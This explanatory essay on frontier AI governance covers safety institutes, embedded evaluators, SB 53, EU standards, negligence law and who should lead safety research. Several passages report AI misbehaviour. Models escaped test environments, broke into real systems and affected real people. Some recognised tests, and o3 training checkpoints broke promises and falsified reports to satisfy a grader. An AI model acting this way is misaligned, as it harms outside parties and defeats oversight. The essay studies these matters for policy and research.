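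CAISI and its predecessor have both run tests and written guidance. A draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models came out in July 2024, and a second version followed in January 2025. METR's *Updates* lists a response to the first draft, in which METR asked for more guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities and on robust safeguards. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. Developers are not required to follow any of these documents.

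Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce set up in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and concentrates on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It has also published principles for evaluating safeguards and a free software package, Inspect, that other laboratories can use to run the same tests.

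By 2025 the British institute had about £66 million a year, while Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Both institutes changed their names and priorities within two years of opening, and the American change followed an election. A standard that relied on CAISI for its tests could lose them if a new administration had other priorities. CAISI's leadership has also changed. Its predecessor's first director left in February 2025. In April 2026, Transformer's newsletter issue *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* named Chris Fall as the reported new director.

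A law could protect an institute's purpose and budget. Without one, it helps if several institutes use the same published methods, so that others can continue the work if one stops. Both renamed institutes kept testing dangerous capabilities, but Britain's explicitly stopped working on bias. Work on harms that political parties disagree about is probably the most likely to be cut.

### Three routes to an international standard

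Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how government institutes could turn such work into international standards. Fort thinks they are well placed because they have technical staff and public authority, and can bring together experts from their own countries. They also don't depend on income from selling standards, as ISO and IEC partly do. The paper compares three routes by how quickly each could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate the resulting standards would be, and how much expertise each could draw on.

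- A group of like-minded governments, made up of the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024. Fort rates this route high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, and suggests using it for safety thresholds.
- The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories. This route scores medium for speed and legitimacy and high for expertise. It suits basic measures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.
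- The global membership of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. It has high legitimacy but scores low on speed and expertise. Fort's example for this route is shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Fort would use all three together, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent.

The first route has made the most visible progress. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network does not appear to have agreed on a safety threshold, which was Fort's main example of what such a group could do.

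Agreement on thresholds may be harder than the paper suggests, because the like-minded governments agree less than they did in Seoul. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The American-Chinese route does not appear to have produced a standard either. NIST's zero drafts follow a version of the third route, since NIST prepares the text and a formal committee then takes it over.

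### How outside evaluators get in

Evaluators used to see a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, those groups examined areas such as cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory experiments.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is not enough. When OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the problem had arisen much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company that develops it before release, and much of the risk depends on monitoring and procedures that a test of the model doesn't cover. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

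In February and March 2026, METR tried a wider kind of assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). In September, Anthropic promised to go further by embedding evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

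Access still starts with a negotiated agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one. OpenAI screens the nonprofit's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. They then work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI provides. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions.

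If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

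Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the agreements' scope and the main limits on what each group can publish.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in set categories |
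| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work against their developer without detection | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
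| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some lessons |

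METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest, though it excludes customer data and legally privileged material. It also normally excludes the design of the models, because METR works with Anthropic's competitors and could leak it by accident. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's staff at OpenAI can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish something an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal.

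Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, which appears to conflict with Altman's promise.

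METR takes no fee from either company. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire differs because it is a company and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, though Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication so there is time for responsible disclosure. The reported terms at Anthropic don't include a delay, but they give Anthropic the final say on whether information falls into a category it can remove. METR may then disclose what access it had and whether it thought a removal was justified.

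Outside researchers with a right to publish may still have to withhold much of their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only set categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

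That may be enough for a reader who trusts METR, but it is much less useful to a standards committee, which needs the evidence to write a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if they have to rely on judgements whose basis nobody else can examine. She also thinks it is too early to talk about auditing while companies make few claims about risk that are precise enough to check. Embedded evaluators could help by working out which claims an auditor could check, as long as they can publish their methods.

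### Goodwill, talent and secrecy

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks ties like these might disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

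The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is sound. Unlike the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, who have a government agency behind them, METR can't stop a release. But an evaluator without authority can still find faults that a company has missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later ran an exercise at OpenAI with similar results.

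Those exercises also show that a very small team can do useful work, which partly answers the worry about scarce talent. But METR now evaluates or reviews several of the largest developers, and its methods could become the standard simply because few others are available. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers lend engineers to build the shared equipment, and that scholarships tied to a period of service bring more people into evaluation.

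Secrecy is harder to deal with. A group with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Moving the work into government might improve security, but officials could classify findings that the public and standards committees need. The three levels of disclosure in the Council on Foreign Relations plan would limit such secrecy only if someone outside the security agencies could challenge classification decisions.

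Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until governments act, evaluators will depend on agreements like those of October and November. Multiyear contracts would make it harder for a developer to shut evaluators out after a bad report, but a developer that never signed one could still refuse to let them in.

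## The case for binding law, and how law uses voluntary standards

A law could require developers to admit evaluators, and could let a public body stop a release if the evaluators found something alarming. Supporters of binding law think catastrophic risks call for both. A voluntary standard covers only the companies that accept it, and a single company that refuses could cause a catastrophe even if all the others comply.

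Suppose seven developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, and following a good standard would cut this to 0.1 per cent. If all seven follow it, their combined risk is about 0.7 per cent per year. If one refuses, the combined risk rises to about 1.6 per cent, and that company accounts for well over half of it. The threat of losing customers may not persuade it to comply, because most of the people a disaster would harm are not its customers.

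### An authority able to say no

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would assess every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the government then judged the risk unacceptable, it could block or reverse the model's release.

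The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The power to block would cover only the four dangers, and Amodei wants protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

The US government has already shown that it can stop a model without such a law. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), written during the June dispute over Anthropic's models, points out that nobody had settled who should make the decision, what evidence should trigger it or how the public would know it was justified. A statute could settle those questions in advance, and a developer could go to court if officials ignored it.

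Developers themselves have asked for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, around the time a bipartisan draft bill appeared in Congress. But developers disagree about who should have the final say. Amodei's proposed agency could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis's proposed body would begin with voluntary reviews. Axios reports that Sam Altman favours an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

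Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. In September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. The criticism applies most directly to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose founders would approve the rules they have to follow. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a milder view, arguing that the White House Accord could work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

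### The reply from supporters of voluntary rules

Trump adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He expects that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, gained an advantage (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

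The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, has been fairly favourable to the 2026 commitments. Londono calls them "in many ways a positive step", despite the questions they leave open. In a separate article, he warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. He argues that if the government tightens the rules each time models improve, it will probably impose even harsher ones when more powerful models arrive.

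His colleague Frazier (2026) is cautious even about a private regulator. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* would limit new governance to clear market failures affecting AI adoption and research, and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. Economists also count harm to third parties as a market failure, so a somewhat broader version of this test would allow rules on catastrophic risk.

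The worry about queues is reasonable. The FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new type of airliner, but frontier developers release several models a year, so an AI agency would have to finish each review in weeks. If it had staff for 12 reviews a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight would still be waiting at the end of the year. Congress could let a company release its model once a deadline passed, but then an understaffed agency would let some models through without finishing their reviews.

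An agency can also fail to use its power to say no. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator of frontier AI would also be tempted to rely on the developers' staff.

Amodei accepts part of the argument that law can freeze bad rules in place. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures. He thinks this changed when Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. That makes the case for binding rules on cyberattacks stronger than the case for equally detailed rules on loss of control,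 which he describes as a danger still to come.

The FAA, however, relies on outside bodies for some technical standards. For aircraft software, it accepts DO-178C, a documentation and testing standard from RTCA, a private nonprofit. A manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade the FAA that the method is good enough. An AI agency could treat test methods the same way. Even without a new agency, a voluntary standard can gain legal force in several ways.

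### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a frontier safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The first subject listed in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

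This clause does not require a developer to adopt any standard. A developer could write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum's guidance but preferred its own methods. But it has to publish that decision, and anyone can compare it with what competitors have written.

The standards get their legal force from a different provision, which requires the company to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the company to a particular testing standard, the company must follow that standard. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

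Under SB 53, a developer can escape a commitment by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also promise little in the first place. The Attorney General can check a commitment like "we follow standard X before every release", but there is almost nothing to check in "we draw on relevant standards where appropriate". Companies that make the most specific commitments therefore face the most legal risk, although those that make vague ones may look worse in public.

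The section on incident reporting links state law to outside guidance more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards. If it does, failing to meet the guidance breaks state law, even if the guidance is voluntary under federal law.

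Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company at the revenue threshold.

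SB 53's computing threshold shows how a legal rule can stay fixed while technology changes. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. A model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 4 × 10²⁵ a year later, and SB 53 would not cover a company that trained nothing larger. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

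Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should go further than SB 53. Under its proposal, agencies could start formal standard-setting, draw minimum safety measures from the best practices in companies' commitments, and require every company to follow them. Developers would still supply much of the rules' content but could no longer choose which parts applied to them.

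### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union has connected law and voluntary standards in this way since 1985. A law sets broad requirements, such as that a toy must be safe, and the European standards bodies write the details. The Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not.

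A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method meets the law. Suppose the AI Act requires a system to be adequately accurate and a listed standard specifies a test. A company that passes the test can show the result to an inspector, while a competitor that uses its own test would first have to explain why that test was a good one. Many companies therefore treat these standards as close to compulsory.

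The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping gives no protection against a complaint about cybersecurity. The arrangement also gives a private committee considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards to people who asked for them, although the standards bodies sell them and claim copyright.

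For general-purpose models, the AI Act offers the same presumption, but the standards bodies have not yet written the standards, so developers can use a code of practice in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, about a thousand people and organisations took part, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most powerful models. They agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents.

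Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not a presumption of conformity. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it had the same legal duties but had to show by other means that it met them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

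Like the Seoul commitments, the code gives companies some freedom, because each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the code is stricter, because the Commission can ask for the evidence and reject a company's case.

European and American rules also cover different models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of frontier regulation but disagree on definitions and scope. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but outside SB 53.

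### Standards in negligence cases

A standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Lawyers often use industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States for this reason. Their main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which no federal law requires developers to follow.

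Following a standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win, and ignoring one is not automatically negligent. In the best-known American case on this point, two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply receivers.

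In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the decision rested on the cost of a receiver compared with the cost of the lost cargo. Hand later put the same reasoning into a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

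This rule limits what developers could gain from a weak standard. If the three founders of the Standards Authority agreed on a lenient test, a jury could still find that all three had been careless. The rule also gives them a reason to write a demanding standard, which would be better evidence in their favour.

Negligence law is a poor protection against catastrophe because courts usually award damages only after the harm. A company with $20 billion in assets cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Plaintiffs also need evidence that developers hold, although a court can order developers to hand it over.

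### Audits, purchasing and insurance

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires a large frontier AI developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

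Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The developer still hires the auditor, so the ban on financial interests may not remove the commercial pressure that affected the factory inspections in Gujarat. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

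The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase has a settled meaning, because recognised bodies have written detailed standards for auditors over many decades. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so the standards body that first produces a credible one may determine what the Illinois law requires. ISO/IEC 42006 and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 are early candidates, and the Standards Authority plans rules on who may audit. Companies that write those rules would help decide how strictly the state checks them.

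California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system of standards while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements.

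A large buyer can also turn a voluntary document into a condition of sale. The US Defense Department now requires many contractors that handle sensitive information to meet NIST's cybersecurity guideline SP 800-171, which companies outside government contracting can ignore. The department could ask for a recognised capability evaluation when it buys a frontier model, though a developer with enough other customers might refuse.

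Insurers can apply similar pressure. Almost fifty years before ASME published its code, the Hartford Steam Boiler company was inspecting boilers before it insured them. According to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts consider both whether nuclear operators meet the minimum rules and how well they manage risk. Good records can make insurance easier to get.

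AI insurers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, whereas boiler insurers could learn from thousands of boilers and frequent explosions. Even a willing insurer would cap its payout. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits operators' liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers that adopted strict safety practices, with a federal body certifying that they had done so. They acknowledge that a cap would not limit the damage itself.

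### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own frameworks. "The state, not companies themselves," would set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state would gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

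The proposals depart from Newsom's earlier position. In 2024 he vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, saying it would have applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering how people used it. His office now points to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

California could write the baseline standards itself or adopt existing ones by reference, as many American states did with the boiler code. Adoption by reference saves time and uses the industry's expertise, but a law usually names a particular edition. When the standards body revises its text, the old edition stays in force until the state updates the law. For a test of a model's hacking ability, a one-year delay could make the legal requirement nearly useless. The state could let an agency approve new editions quickly, though that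 would give more power to the body that writes them.

These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could also pass a federal law that overrides the state's rules.

### A worked case

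Suppose an industry consortium publishes a guide recommending that outside experts try to bypass a model's safeguards before every major release. A developer covered by SB 53 skips this step, which would have cost $2 million. Criminals then find a jailbreak and use the model to attack a group of hospitals. Twelve patients are seriously injured, and the harm totals $150 million.

Under SB 53, much depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. The same text would also matter in a negligence case.

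| What the framework contains | Likely position under SB 53 | Effect in a negligence case |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to follow the guide | A breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and perhaps another for a false statement about compliance | Strong evidence that the developer knew of the precaution and thought it worthwhile |
| A decision to use other tests instead | No breach, if the developer ran those tests | The developer has to defend its choice |
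| Nothing about standards or best practices | A breach, because the framework lacks a required subject | The claimants can argue that the developer never considered the precaution |

The developer probably would not have to report the attack to the state as a critical safety incident. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, but here criminals directed the model.

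The patients and hospitals cannot sue for the SB 53 penalty, but the law leaves their other remedies intact. In a negligence case, they would present the guide as evidence of what reasonable care required. If outside testing would have cut the chance of such an attack from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, it would have reduced the expected loss by 3 per cent of $150 million, or $4.5 million. That is more than the $2 million the testing would have cost, so the developer was careless by Hand's formula. Showing that its competitors also ignored the guide would not excuse the developer.

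Proving causation would be harder. The claimants would have to show that outside experts would probably have found this jailbreak, and that the attack would have failed or done less harm without the model's help. The developer would blame the criminals, and the claimants would reply that the safeguards were meant to prevent criminal misuse.

A breach of SB 53 might make the patients' case easier to prove. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. But the developer could argue that SB 53 concerns much larger disasters, and a judge might agree.

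If the claimants won in full, the developer would owe $150 million, compared with a penalty of perhaps $1 million or $2 million under SB 53. The case could take years. Amodei's proposal would have required outside testing for cyberattack risks before release. If the testers had found the weakness, the government could have kept the model off the market until the developer fixed it.

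## Whether frontier developers are well placed to lead the research

Testing before release would have protected the hospitals in that example only if somebody had already worked out how to find such a jailbreak. Whoever leads that kind of research will influence voluntary standards and the laws that rely on them. The case for developers leading it depends on their access to the models, the skill of their researchers, their choice of subjects and their willingness to publish. The evidence is much stronger for their access than for their willingness to publish.

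Leading a study means choosing its question, designing it and deciding what to report. A developer can give a study access, money or staff without doing any of these.

### Access to models and training runs

Researchers cannot answer some questions about a model by studying only the finished version. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may end up doing what its developers intend or producing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These behaviours look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

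Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

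The measure is a subtraction:

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. One that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved during training, none of which had received safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when they said the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points. The gap also widened on another test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports.

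To check whether the change was specific to the grader, the team repeated the exercise with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and with other pairs of authorities. The gaps were larger in later versions of o3 when a conflict involved the grader, but changed comparatively little when it was between users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

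These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that the public used. But they suggest that a testing standard should cover versions saved during training as well as the finished model.

No outsider could have measured that trend alone, because OpenAI doesn't release its saved versions and the coding-style tests required 36 retrained copies of each one. But the method didn't depend on private models. The team validated it on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, by training separate copies (called "model organisms") to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy favoured, though it had trouble with the one trained to please users.

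The team also tried it on open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Apollo could have done all of this without OpenAI's private models, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out whether the problem grew during a real training run.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much access to a model matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits what evaluators say about testing from outside.

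The volume of records is another obstacle for outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. METR could hardly have run that search from outside, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find the missing transcripts if it had not been preparing material for METR.

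The evaluators now working inside the companies could help test how much of the developers' advantage can be shared with others. METR's team at Anthropic could repeat a study done by Anthropic's staff, using the same material. If METR reached the same answer in a similar time, that would suggest the advantage comes mostly from access that developers could grant to others. If it kept failing because it lacked knowledge that only long-serving employees have, the developers would have a much better claim to lead.

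### Skill

Frontier developers employ many of the field's most influential researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six leading American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper by how many of its authors worked at each institution. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers, averaging 78 citations each, and the universities produced 3,578, averaging 22.

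Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six universities.

Citations measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct, and researchers may cite a company's paper because they use its model. The count also leaves out METR, Apollo and the government institutes, the main alternatives to developers for leading this research, so it can't show that developers are better at it than specialist evaluators.

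In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. It also found that all the models except o3, Anthropic's own included, were sometimes sycophantic, agreeing with users when they should not have.

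OpenAI found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when they conflicted with a user's, but was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions meant to provoke false statements. OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

The exchange showed that competitors can find faults in one another's models and will sometimes publish results that make a rival look good. But it covered only released models, so a well-funded outsider could have done much of the work. Each company also knew that the other was testing its models, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism. That summer Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

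Skilled staff still make mistakes that outsiders catch. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

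Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed its practice. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, an outside partner had also built the tests, which were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

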